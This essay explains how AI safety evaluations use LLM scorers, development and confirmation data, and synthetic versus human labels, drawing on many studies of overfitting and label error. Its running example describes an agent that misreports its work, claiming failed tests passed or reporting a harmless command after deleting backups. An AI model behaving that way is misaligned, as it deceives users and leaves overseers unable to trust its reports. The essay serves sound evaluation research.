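# Development Data, Confirmation Data and Independent Human Labels in AI Safety Evaluation

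## What are development data, confirmation data and labels in a safety evaluation?

An AI safety evaluation tests how often, or how badly, an AI system does something unsafe. The system might be a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions, or an agent (a language model that uses tools and works through a task on its own) that wipes a user's files. The result is usually a number, such as the percentage of responses that are unsafe. In most cases, a second language model now decides which responses count as unsafe. The people who write that model's instructions often check its work on the same examples they used while writing the instructions, and in many cases no person has ever judged those examples. Both practices affect how much the final number can be trusted.

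### From items to a number

An item is a single thing to be judged, such as a chatbot response or the full record of an agent's attempt at a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this record a transcript in its guide to agent evaluations. A transcript includes the attempt's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Evaluators usually run each task several times because model outputs vary, so one task can yield many items.

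A label is a recorded judgement on an item, such as "unsafe" or "not unsafe". A person who labels items is a rater. An automated procedure that does the same is a scorer, though many papers call it a "grader", "judge" or "autograder". Most scorers are language models prompted with a rubric, which is a set of written rules for what counts as unsafe. Some return a score instead of a yes or no, and a threshold turns the score into a label. The headline result is the percentage of items labelled unsafe, so if a scorer flags 12 of 300 responses, the result is 4%.

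CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that many safety metrics are proxies for the risk people care about. For example, evaluators can't stage a biological attack to find out whether a chatbot would help with one, so they check whether it can give accurate laboratory protocols. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats evaluations as ordinary experiments and suggests asking what each one measured and which claims that supports. When a scorer supplies the labels, the evaluation measures how often the scorer flagged an item. Further evidence about the scorer is needed to support a claim about how often the system was unsafe.

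Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model, working as an agent, misreports its work to the user. The agent might say that all the tests pass when two of them failed, or summarise a document it never opened. The team needs the whole transcript to check this, because a false final message can have the same wording as a true one. (AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also analyses transcripts alongside pass rates, partly because a bug can stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise solve.) So the team builds a scorer that reads transcripts and marks each one "misreported" or "not misreported".

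The team has two sets of data. The first contains 1,000 transcripts written by a language model, which was instructed to show an agent reporting its work honestly in some and misreporting it in others. The team uses these instructions as the labels. The second set contains 10,000 real, unlabeled transcripts from the new model. The team would like to publish the percentage of runs in which the new model misreports its work.

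### Two things under test

That sentence depends on two tests, one of the new model and one of the scorer. If the scorer flags 5% of the real transcripts, the published figure will be the same whether the model misreported in those runs or never misreported and the scorer mistook clumsy wording for dishonesty.

Anthropic describes a real case in which a model found a better solution for the user but failed the evaluation as written, because the success criteria were faulty. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured how test conditions change a model's apparent safety, describes language-model judges as the default for open-ended outputs and uses one itself. It acknowledges that its multiple-choice and open-ended safety scores could differ because of how each was scored, even if the model behaved the same way in both.

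To describe a scorer's mistakes, one compares its labels with the truth. There are four possible results for each transcript:

| | The agent did misreport | The agent did not misreport |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorer flags it** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Scorer does not flag it** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four measures come out of the counts in these cells:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe items that the scorer flags: TP / (TP + FN).
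- Specificity is the share of truly safe items that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe: TP / (TP + FP).
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly unsafe: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

The team wants to publish the prevalence, but the scorer produces the flagged share, (TP + FP) divided by all items. The two are equal only if there are as many false positives as false negatives. Precision is also easy to misread, because it depends on prevalence as well as on the scorer. The team set the prevalence in the synthetic pile when it decided how many dishonest agents to ask for, but nobody knows the prevalence in the real pile.

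*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the resulting bias with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and whose specificity is 0.7. If the team used that judge, it would measure a misreporting rate of about 30% for a model that never misreports and about 90% for a model that always does. Because the error makes the best models look worse and the worst models look better, it also makes comparisons between models unreliable. The team can correct the bias if it knows the scorer's sensitivity and specificity. The paper estimates both from a calibration set, in which humans and the judge label the same items. The team does not have such a set yet.

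How much each kind of mistake matters depends on the scorer's purpose. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a system that looks for problems in patients' prescriptions. The study's automated scorer gave zero marks for both false alarms and missed problems, a choice made for research purposes. The paper says a system in real use might put more weight on sensitivity, since a missed medication risk does more harm than a flag that a doctor dismisses.

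The definitions so far refer to the truth, but nobody has direct access to it. In practice, evaluators check a scorer against a reference label, which they treat as correct but which can be wrong. In the NHS study, the reference labels came from one expert clinician, whose assessments disagreed with validated indicators of prescribing safety at a rate of 30.1%. The indicators may be the cruder measure, so this doesn't show that the clinician was wrong 30.1% of the time. It does mean that a scorer could match the clinician perfectly and still be some way from the truth.

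The study had no second clinician, so it could not report inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters who label the same items separately give the same labels. When raters disagree, they can settle on a label by discussion or bring in another rater, and either process is called adjudication. Blinding applies earlier, while raters are labelling. It keeps them from seeing the scorer's verdict or one another's labels, and from knowing what result the team hopes for.

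### Synthetic items and synthetic labels

People often talk about "synthetic data" as if it were one thing. An item is synthetic if a model wrote it for testing, as opposed to its having arisen in use. A label is synthetic if it comes from a model's judgement, or from the instruction that produced the item, and no person judged the item itself. Either can occur without the other:

| | Synthetic label | Human label |
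|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic item** | A model writes a transcript on the instruction "the agent hides a failed test", and the team records it as "misreported" on the strength of the instruction. | A rater reads that model-written transcript and decides whether the agent in it misreported. |
| **Real item** | A language model reads a transcript of the new model's actual work and marks it "misreported". | A rater reads the transcript of the actual work and decides. |

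The team's 1,000 transcripts belong in the top left cell. The 10,000 real ones can't be placed in the table until somebody labels them, and if the scorer does it, they go in the bottom left. The scorer's verdicts are synthetic labels even when the transcripts are real, so they can't serve as the reference for checking the scorer.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) is harder to classify. It adds faults to the runs of clinical agents, such as a wrong number or a missing step, and tests whether judges can tell each faulty run from its correct counterpart. The label comes from the edit, so it is synthetic by the definition above. It is probably more reliable than most synthetic labels, because the researchers know that the fault was added, whereas a model told to write a dishonest agent may fail to write one. Planted faults may still not resemble the ones that agents commit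 unprompted, so the study also compares two of its non-LLM checkers on unmodified runs. Batalis raises a similar concern about biology tests, that spotting errors someone added to a published protocol does not show that a model can troubleshoot a failed experiment.

### Development and confirmation

A development set is data the team may look at and use to build, tune or choose the scorer, its prompt, its rubric or its threshold. A confirmation set is data the team keeps out of those choices and uses to test a claim it fixed beforehand. The team freezes, or fixes, the scorer, the rubric, the threshold, the rules for excluding items and the analysis before anyone sees the confirmation labels.

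Development data and confirmation data differ in how people have used them. Three hundred transcripts with excellent human labels can start as a confirmation set. If someone then reads through the scorer's mistakes on them and rewrites the prompt, they become a development set for the new prompt. A good score on them no longer confirms much, since the new prompt may be fitted to those particular transcripts.

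Scientists debated this long before language models existed. Exploratory research looks through data for ideas, and confirmatory research tests an idea on data that had no part in suggesting it. In 2012 the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues complained, in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, that psychologists almost never commit to a method of analysis before they see the data. They are then tempted to tune the analysis until it gives the result they want. This tuning invalidates the usual statistical tests, and readers have almost no way to tell how much of it was done.

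Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, call much the same pair "postdiction" and "prediction". They recommend preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan, usually in a public registry, before they know the outcomes. In one of their examples, a researcher predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, and decides afterwards that the one that improved was the relevant one. Similarly, a team that promises its scorer will "work well" can pick sensitivity, precision or overall accuracy after seeing which looks best.

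This can happen without dishonesty, because every dataset allows many defensible analyses, and seeing the data makes some of them feel more natural than others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested multi-agent arrangements and found a statistically significant improvement in safety in 74.2% of the analysis specifications it explored. A paper that used only one specification could have reported in good faith either that there was a significant improvement or that there wasn't.

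Nosek and colleagues recommend that researchers with one large dataset split it, explore one part freely, and keep the other sealed until they have written down their predictions. In a safety evaluation, these parts are the development set and the confirmation set. Exploration is as important as confirmation in this scheme because it produces the scorer to be confirmed. The distinction also applies to scorers because a scorer is a method, and *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* argues that research on methods has the same weakness as research on people. It also warns that researchers can unintentionally present an exploratory finding as a confirmed one.

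*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, published in 2021, argues against both groups that preregistration is not necessary for valid statistical inference and can even do harm. Nosek and colleagues admit that the experimental evidence for its benefits is thin, and base their case on theory and some correlations. The paper's statistical point seems right, because researchers who know exactly how the data influenced their choices can in principle correct for it. But a team that has rewritten a prompt forty times after reading transcripts can hardly describe that influence, let alone correct for it, so using fresh data is easier.

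In the running example, the 1,000 synthetic transcripts are development data. The 10,000 real ones could supply a confirmation set, but they need reference labels first. If those labels come from a system closely related to the scorer, the two may agree because they make the same mistakes. A labelling process is materially independent of the scorer when their errors have no important common cause. Hiding the data from the team doesn't guarantee this independence.

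### The trouble with "validation"

The literature mostly uses the term "validation set" instead of "development set" or "confirmation set", and it can mean either. In machine learning it usually means data for tuning, which is development data. In medicine and in ordinary speech, however, to validate something is to confirm that it works.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) reviewed 201 papers on AI systems that diagnose disease from medical images in *Inconsistency in the Use of the Term “Validation”*. In 118 papers "validation" meant tuning, in 74 it meant testing the finished system, and in 9 it meant both. A report that an algorithm did well "in validation" could therefore refer to a confirmed result or to the score its makers tuned it to get.

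Regulators have not settled on one meaning of "validation" either. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, reserves the word for objective evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use, and asks companies not to use it for training or tuning. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses "validation data" for data that serves to evaluate and tune a system during development. It uses "testing data" for the independent evaluation that confirms the system's performance before it goes on the market. A company selling the same diagnostic software in the EU and the US would therefore need two different terms for its tuning data.

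## Why can the data used to build a scorer not also confirm it?

Suppose the team that wants to measure misreporting has 200 labeled transcripts, and every label is correct. (In practice labels are often wrong, especially synthetic ones, but this section's problem arises even with perfect labels.) The team writes 40 versions of the scorer's prompt, runs each on all 200 transcripts, and keeps the one that gets the most right. If the team then reports that prompt's accuracy on those transcripts, the figure will usually be too high.

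### The best of forty prompts

Start with the case where all 40 prompts are equally good, and each would label 80% of transcripts correctly in the long run. On a particular 200 transcripts, a prompt will get a few more or a few less than 160 right, depending on which transcripts happen to be in the set. The standard error gives the typical size of this luck:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

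A single prompt tested once will therefore score between about 74% and 86% most of the time, and its score will be right on average. But the team reports the highest of 40 scores. If the scores vary independently, the highest will be on average about 2.16 standard errors, or about 6 points, above the mean, so the winning prompt will look about 86% accurate. If the team then runs it on 200 new transcripts, its expected score is 80%, because its luck on the first 200 doesn't carry over.

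Real prompts differ in quality, so picking the highest-scoring one also tends to select a better prompt. Suppose the true accuracies of the 40 prompts vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The winner will then look about 89% accurate, but its true accuracy will be about 84% on average. The team was right to try 40 prompts because it got a better scorer, but it can't use the same 200 transcripts to measure how good that scorer is.

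Trying fewer prompts reduces the bias, but slowly. The best of ten equally good prompts would still look about 84% accurate. A larger set of transcripts also reduces the bias. With 800 transcripts, the standard error halves and the best of 40 prompts would look about 83% accurate.

Similarity between the prompts also reduces the inflation. Forty rewordings of one prompt will make many of the same mistakes, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, the expected inflation is roughly 2.16 × 2.8 × √(1 − ρ) points. Two prompts with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would give the same label on 68% of transcripts. If they agree on 92% instead, ρ is 0.75 and the inflation falls to about 3 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of overlap in 66 models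 that classify photos from ImageNet, a standard test for image recognition. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photos, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

The example so far assumes that the team wrote all 40 prompts before testing any of them. In practice, people look at each score before deciding what to try next, which can make the error much larger. For k scorers fixed in advance and n items, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n). Mania and colleagues note that a simple adaptive strategy can raise it to about √(k / n).

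If 40 scorers guess at random on 200 items, split evenly between safe and unsafe, the best of them will look about 58% accurate. If the team then reverses the verdicts of every scorer that was right less than half the time and lets all 40 vote, the vote will look about 64% accurate on those 200 items but will still be right only half the time on new ones. A team does something similar when it keeps every rewording that helped its scorer judge one or two more transcripts correctly.

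### Choices that nobody counts

A team that tests 40 prompts knows it made 40 attempts, but other choices that don't look like attempts also make a dataset unfit to confirm the scorer.

Rewriting the rubric after reading failures is probably the most common way to fit a scorer to its development data. A researcher opens the 40 transcripts that the scorer got wrong, notices that in five of them the agent had only rounded a number, and adds a line saying that rounding doesn't count as misreporting. On the next run, the scorer gets those five right, and its accuracy rises by 2.5 points. The log would show only the two runs, not the reading that led to the new line. The line may be a good rule, but those five transcripts can't show that, because the researcher wrote it to fit them.

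Setting a threshold means choosing among many scorers. If a scorer gives each transcript a score from 0 to 100, and the team sets the cut-off at 63 because accuracy peaks there, the team has picked the best of about a hundred scorers. Neighbouring cut-offs classify most transcripts the same way, so this inflates the measured accuracy less than picking the best of a hundred unrelated prompts would.

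Dropping ambiguous items can raise measured accuracy more. Say the scorer got 160 of 200 transcripts right, and the team then removes 20 as too ambiguous. If 12 of those 20 were among the scorer's mistakes, its accuracy goes from 80% to 84% (152 of 180). Each removal may be easy to defend, but people are more likely to notice that a transcript is ambiguous when they are trying to work out why the scorer got it wrong.

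If the team picks the metric after seeing the results, even a useless scorer can look good. For example, if 10 of the 200 transcripts contain misreporting, a scorer that never flags anything is 95% accurate, even though its sensitivity is zero.

A system can be overfitted to a test, meaning fitted to its particular items, even when those items are completely hidden, because scores carry information about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls repeated score reports a slow leak and gives the example of ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

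### Choosing a scorer can decide the result

Many safety claims are comparisons. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. The choice of scorer can change the result of such a comparison, even when every candidate scorer looks reasonable.

The best evidence comes from social science, where researchers now use language models to label large collections of text. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions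 than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the original reference labels, most of them from human annotators, and again with labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one they reached with the reference labels.

Someone who wanted to create or hide a statistically significant difference could nearly always do so by choosing a suitable combination. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced one. Where the reference labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Some of the 18 models were very small, and careful researchers might not use them. With only the seven best models, it was still possible to create a difference in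 69.7% of cases and to hide one in 68.1%.

Baumann and colleagues estimate that even honest researchers who picked a reasonable combination would reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to finding a difference that doesn't exist and to missing or reversing a real one.

Luck with the sample explains only part of this. Among hypotheses where no difference existed, randomly assigned labels produced a false difference for 8%, while labels from GPT-4o did so for 26%, probably because a model's mistakes fall unevenly on the two groups. Similarly, if a scorer is lenient towards polished writing and the new model writes more polished summaries than the old one, the new model will look more honest, even if more transcripts are collected.

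Better prompts didn't offer much protection. A prompt's level of detail and whether it included worked examples accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. But the same study found that small rephrasings could change a model's labels a lot.

These rates come from models of the GPT-4o and Llama 3 era, and current ones are far better. A conclusion also counted as wrong if a hypothesis just reached significance with the reference labels and just missed it with the model's labels, and error rates were highest near that threshold. On the other hand, the researchers dropped items on which human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones. Borderline cases also can't explain the results that reversed direction. I expect newer models to make fewer of these errors, but not to eliminate them.

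### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Reusing a test set often does less harm than this. In 2019, researchers checked popular machine learning tests that had been reused for years and found much less damage than most people expected.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that had been heavily used for almost ten years, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested a decade's worth of models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

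The models' rankings hardly changed on the new test, so overfitting may not explain the drop. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new ones, because researchers had more chances to tune them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, but they couldn't rule out that reusing the old test had hurt every model about equally, which would leave the rankings intact.

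*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication matched new images to old ones. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

The replication also shows how much exclusion rules can change a result. Recht's team asked at least ten people whether each candidate image showed the object in question, and used the answers to build three test sets of correctly labelled images. Average accuracy was 2 percentage points higher than on the original test for the images people had picked most often, and 12 points lower for images picked about as often as the original ones. A safety team that drops its ambiguous transcripts makes the same kind of choice.

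Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a broader check. It splits each competition's test data into a public part, used for the scores entrants see during the competition, and a private part that decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores across 120 competitions, one of which had over 35,000 submissions. They found little overfitting. Even among the top entries, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

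*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one exception, from a physics competition with nearly 2,000 participants. The team in first place on the public ranking had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It finished eighth on the private data, which is a real drop but still a very good result.

### When the winning score is the published score

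Kaggle's results are reassuring partly because the ranking is based on a second dataset. Without one, the same score would be used to choose the winner and to report how well it did.

This happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions leading up to the release of Llama 4.

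The researchers couldn't see the scores of those private versions, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. But four other models scored between the two, so a company that published only the higher score would have passed all four without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

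Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their simulated versions differed in true skill, so part of the gain was real. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this gain, 100 points from 10 versions and 50 points from 20. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. The experiment with identical models doesn't depend on the simulation and is the simplest case of the best-of-many problem.

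### Why safety evaluations are more exposed

The reassuring evidence comes mostly from large test sets. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 images are enough to test about 257,000 models fixed in advance and, with 95% probability, measure every model's accuracy to within one percentage point. With 200 transcripts, the team can't expect that precision even for a single prompt.

Among the Kaggle competitions that Roelofs and colleagues treated as outliers, one had a public test set of only 90 items. Another had about 4,000 items, all from recordings of seven people. A safety team could easily have the same problem if its 200 transcripts come from repeated runs of ten tasks. Even methods designed for reusing test data can fail on small sets. The scheme in Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) limits what a leaderboard reveals, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*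 (2016) reports severe overfitting under that scheme on small samples.

Unsafe behaviour is also often rare, so even fewer transcripts can be used to estimate sensitivity. If the new model misreports in 4% of runs, a random sample of 200 transcripts will contain about eight cases, and the estimate depends entirely on those eight. Suppose the team tries 40 scorer prompts, each of which actually catches 75% of cases, and their errors are independent. Each prompt has a 10% chance of catching all eight cases, and the chance that at least one prompt does so is over 98%. The team could then choose that prompt and report a sensitivity of 100%, even though it misses a quarter of all misreporting.

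The number of attempts is also growing, because AI agents now do some of the tuning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents repeatedly propose training methods and use safety benchmarks to improve them. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and in a separate audit with longer conversations. So heavy tuning can produce real improvements, but separate tests were needed to show that it had.

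Finally, the correct answers in a safety evaluation can change during development. Whether an agent "misreported", for example, depends on the rubric. Suppose ten transcripts are labelled as misreporting because the agent never mentioned that it had skipped a test, but the scorer passes them. After reading them, the team decides that omissions shouldn't count and changes the ten labels. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, although the scorer's verdicts didn't change. The new definition may be better, but the team needs new transcripts, labelled under that definition, to learn how well the scorer applies it.

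## What goes wrong when the labels are synthetic?

Suppose the team avoids its earlier mistake with the forty prompts. It splits the 1,000 synthetic transcripts at random into two halves, tunes a scorer on one half, freezes it, and runs it once on the other. The scorer's labels match the synthetic labels on 96% of the transcripts in the second half. Because the team didn't use that half to choose the scorer, picking the best of many attempts hasn't inflated this figure.

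The scorer's true accuracy could still be well below 96%, because the labels only record what the generator (the model that wrote the transcripts) was told to write, and nobody has checked them. If 10% of the labels in the first half are wrong, about 10% in the second half will be wrong too, and for the same reasons. A scorer that makes the same mistakes as the labels will appear accurate on both halves.

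### How shared mistakes raise agreement

With yes-or-no labels, two sources agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. Let e₁ be the scorer's error rate, e₂ the error rate of the label source, and b the share of items on which both are wrong. Adding e₁ and e₂ counts the items in b twice, so at least one source is wrong on e₁ + e₂ − b of the items, and both are right on the remaining 1 − e₁ − e₂ + b. Adding the items on which both are wrong gives:

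agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2b

If both sources are 90% accurate and their errors are independent, b is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and they agree on 82% of items. If they are wrong on exactly the same items, b is 0.1 and they agree on 100%. Here is how four scorers would compare against labels that are 90% accurate:

| Scorer | True accuracy | Both wrong (b) | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | 90% |
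| Errors independent of the labels' errors | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Mostly the same errors as the labels | 90% | 8% | 96% |
| Exactly the same errors as the labels | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The team sees only the last column. If it picks the scorer that agrees most with its labels, it will reject the perfect scorer and choose one that misjudges 10% of transcripts.

A perfect scorer would get only 90% on these labels, because it would disagree with the 10% that are wrong. Any scorer that gets more than 90% must share some of the labels' mistakes. The team's scorer got 96%, so it disagrees with the labels on only 4% of transcripts and must agree with a wrong label on at least 6%. Its true accuracy is therefore at most 94% and could be as low as 86%. Testing on more synthetic transcripts would make the 96% figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the scorer's true accuracy.

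Synthetic labels do less damage when nearly all of them are correct. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests scorers that compare answers with a reference answer, human labels matched the synthetic ones on 97.5% of 3,212 samples. The paper estimates a scorer's accuracy against human labels by assuming that the scorer is equally likely to match a synthetic label whether that label is right or wrong. This assumption fails if the scorer and the synthetic labels share mistakes, but if the human labels are correct, the scorer's agreement with the synthetic labels can differ from its accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Even that error could be too large when the behaviour being measured is rare. If 4% of runs contain misreporting and 2.5% of runs are labelled wrongly, more than half of the runs with misreporting could be labelled as having none.

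Validation becomes circular when labels are treated as correct because models agree on them. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shops, had 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) vote on synthetic labels. Where the majority matched the original label, the study accepted that label without human review. The accepted labels, which covered 11,310 items (88.9% of the total), became part of the ground truth for evaluating the judges.

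If the generator and the majority are both wrong about an item, no person sees it and it counts as a success for the judges. Having people review only the disagreements is a sensible use of their time, but it in effect assumes that b is zero. Many teams don't even take a vote. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing pipelines either treat a judge's output as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections.

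### Transcripts that don't contain what the team asked for

A label taken from an instruction is right only if the generator followed the instruction. A model told to show an agent hiding a failed test may instead have the agent admit the failure in its second-to-last sentence. Conversely, in a transcript meant to show honesty, the agent may report the result of a command it never ran because the generator left out the command.

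Suppose the team asked for 500 transcripts with misreporting, but 50 of them don't contain any. A perfect scorer would flag only the other 450, so its sensitivity would appear to be 90%. If the team then adjusts the prompt until the scorer flags all 500, it will have tuned the scorer to flag honest agents.

A second model can catch some of these errors. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for stress-testing judges, uses Gemini 3 Pro to check whether generated samples match their intended labels. People can also accept, edit or reject each item, but this step is optional. Without it, the labels depend on another model's judgement. One of the four judges the paper tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also from the same family as the checker.

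### Failures that are too easy to spot

Synthetic failures can mislead even when every label is right, because they tend to be more blatant than real ones. Suppose a scorer catches 99% of blatant misreporting and 50% of subtle misreporting. If 95% of the synthetic cases but only 30% of the real ones are blatant, the scorer's measured sensitivity will be about 97%, but it will catch only about 65% of real cases.

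*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 scorers that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for teachers and students. Each scorer looks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a poor response to a student in crisis. The scorers raised so many false alarms that analysts couldn't pick out the real problems, so the company made the scorers more lenient. It instructed about half of them to pass anything that was a judgement call. For most scorers, it also ran the same model several times and counted a failure only if every run flagged it.

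The team built a set of 570 synthetic failures to check that the scorers hadn't become too lenient. People reviewed every case and dropped the borderline ones. The revised scorers flagged all 570.

This shows that the scorers still catch obvious, severe failures of the kinds the team thought to write, which is all Rohlfs and colleagues claim. The team selected scorers for the most critical failures only if they caught every case, so their 100% was guaranteed. Some scorers had as few as 12 cases, and 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 73.5%. The set also couldn't detect the most likely problem with leniency, because a rule to pass judgement calls mostly changes the verdicts on borderline failures, which the team had removed.

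The review of flags instead measured precision, the share of flags that were real failures, using 2,482 invented prompts with ordinary, unedited replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the changes, the scorers raised 4,002 flags, of which the researchers judged only 24 (0.6%) to be real failures. After the changes, they judged 43 of 88 flags (48.9%) to be real.

Even before the changes, the median scorer caught 100% of the synthetic failures, but over 99% of the scorers' flags on ordinary replies were wrong. The synthetic set contained only failures, so it couldn't reveal false alarms, and anyone who looked only at that set would have thought most of the scorers were excellent.

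The flag review has weaknesses too. The researchers sorted the first batch of flags partly with fixed rules and the second entirely by hand, and they had tuned the scorers on the same 2,482 cases. In the paper's text, 20 flags for incomplete answers are counted as false alarms, but in a table caption they are counted as real. Only the count in the text fits the 48.9%. Real traffic would have a different mix of prompts, so precision there could be higher or lower.

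Reviewing only flagged cases also can't show how many failures the scorers missed. The number of real failures found rose from 24 to 43, so the original scorers probably missed some, unless the two reviews counted failures differently.

*Veritas-RPM* (2026) tests a system that suppresses false alarms from remote patient monitoring. It describes known correct answers as the main advantage of simulated data, but all 98 of its simulated cases are false alarms. A system that suppressed every alert, including those for patients in danger, would therefore get a perfect score.

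### Tuning a prompt on synthetic examples

A scorer tuned on synthetic items may get worse at judging real ones if the two differ. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, reports a possible example. It compared several ways of prompting a scorer on four benchmarks that experts had already graded. The simplest gave the model the rubric in a single prompt. Another used DSPy, a software framework that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to reduce error on a set of examples.

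The examples for DSPy were synthetic, but they were checked more carefully than many teams check theirs. GPT-4.1 wrote responses meant to earn a particular score, and a second model, o4-mini, graded them. The pipeline kept a response only if the grade matched the intended score and the text wasn't too similar to existing examples. An expert then scanned the results and corrected any wrong labels they found.

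Dev and colleagues measured each scorer's average distance from the expert grades as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. The optimised prompt did worse than the plain rubric in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gap was on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, where GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.469. The other four models barely changed on HarmBench or got slightly worse. On student essays, GPT-4o's error rose from 0.119 to 0.333, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stayed about the same.

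The researchers suggest that the prompts overfitted the synthetic examples, which probably didn't resemble the real responses. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, for example by running the same optimiser on expert-graded examples. Elaborate prompts may also be part of the problem, because another of their methods, which had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, used no synthetic validation data and still did badly on HarmBench, with an error of 0.436 for GPT-4.1.

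On a benchmark of agent transcripts, four different models had exactly the same error, 0.188, after optimisation. That would be unlikely if they were still judging each transcript individually, and it suggests a more basic fault in the optimised prompts. The researchers found these problems because they had expert grades to compare against, and the synthetic examples alone would not have revealed them.

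### When the generator and the scorer think alike

If one model both writes the transcripts and scores them, its errors affect both the intended labels and the scores. For example, a model may treat a command that deletes the user's backups as one that only clears temporary files. When prompted for an honest transcript, it may write one in which the agent runs that command and reports clearing temporary files. The same model will probably score the transcript as honest, so the score will match the intended label even though the agent's report is false.

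In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's own knowledge limits its ability to judge answers. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 160 finance questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions, and human experts marked each response three times. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict. They then asked five of the models to judge the rest with a reference answer written by a person, with the judge's own answer as the reference, or with no reference.

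In one test, the judge had to pick the correct response out of two. When GPT-4o used its own answers as the reference, it agreed with the experts much less on questions it had got wrong. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.86 on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong. With a human-written reference, kappa was 0.83 even on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong.

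A popular benchmark already contained errors of this kind. The 40 maths and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had written the reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of those 40 answers were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

A person doesn't necessarily have to write the reference, though. On questions GPT-4o could answer, average kappa across the judges was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had verified them, and 0.46 with no reference. Whether the reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it, but people had to establish which answers were correct. Current models could answer many more of these questions, but evaluators now use them to judge harder work, including long agent runs, where the models will have gaps too.

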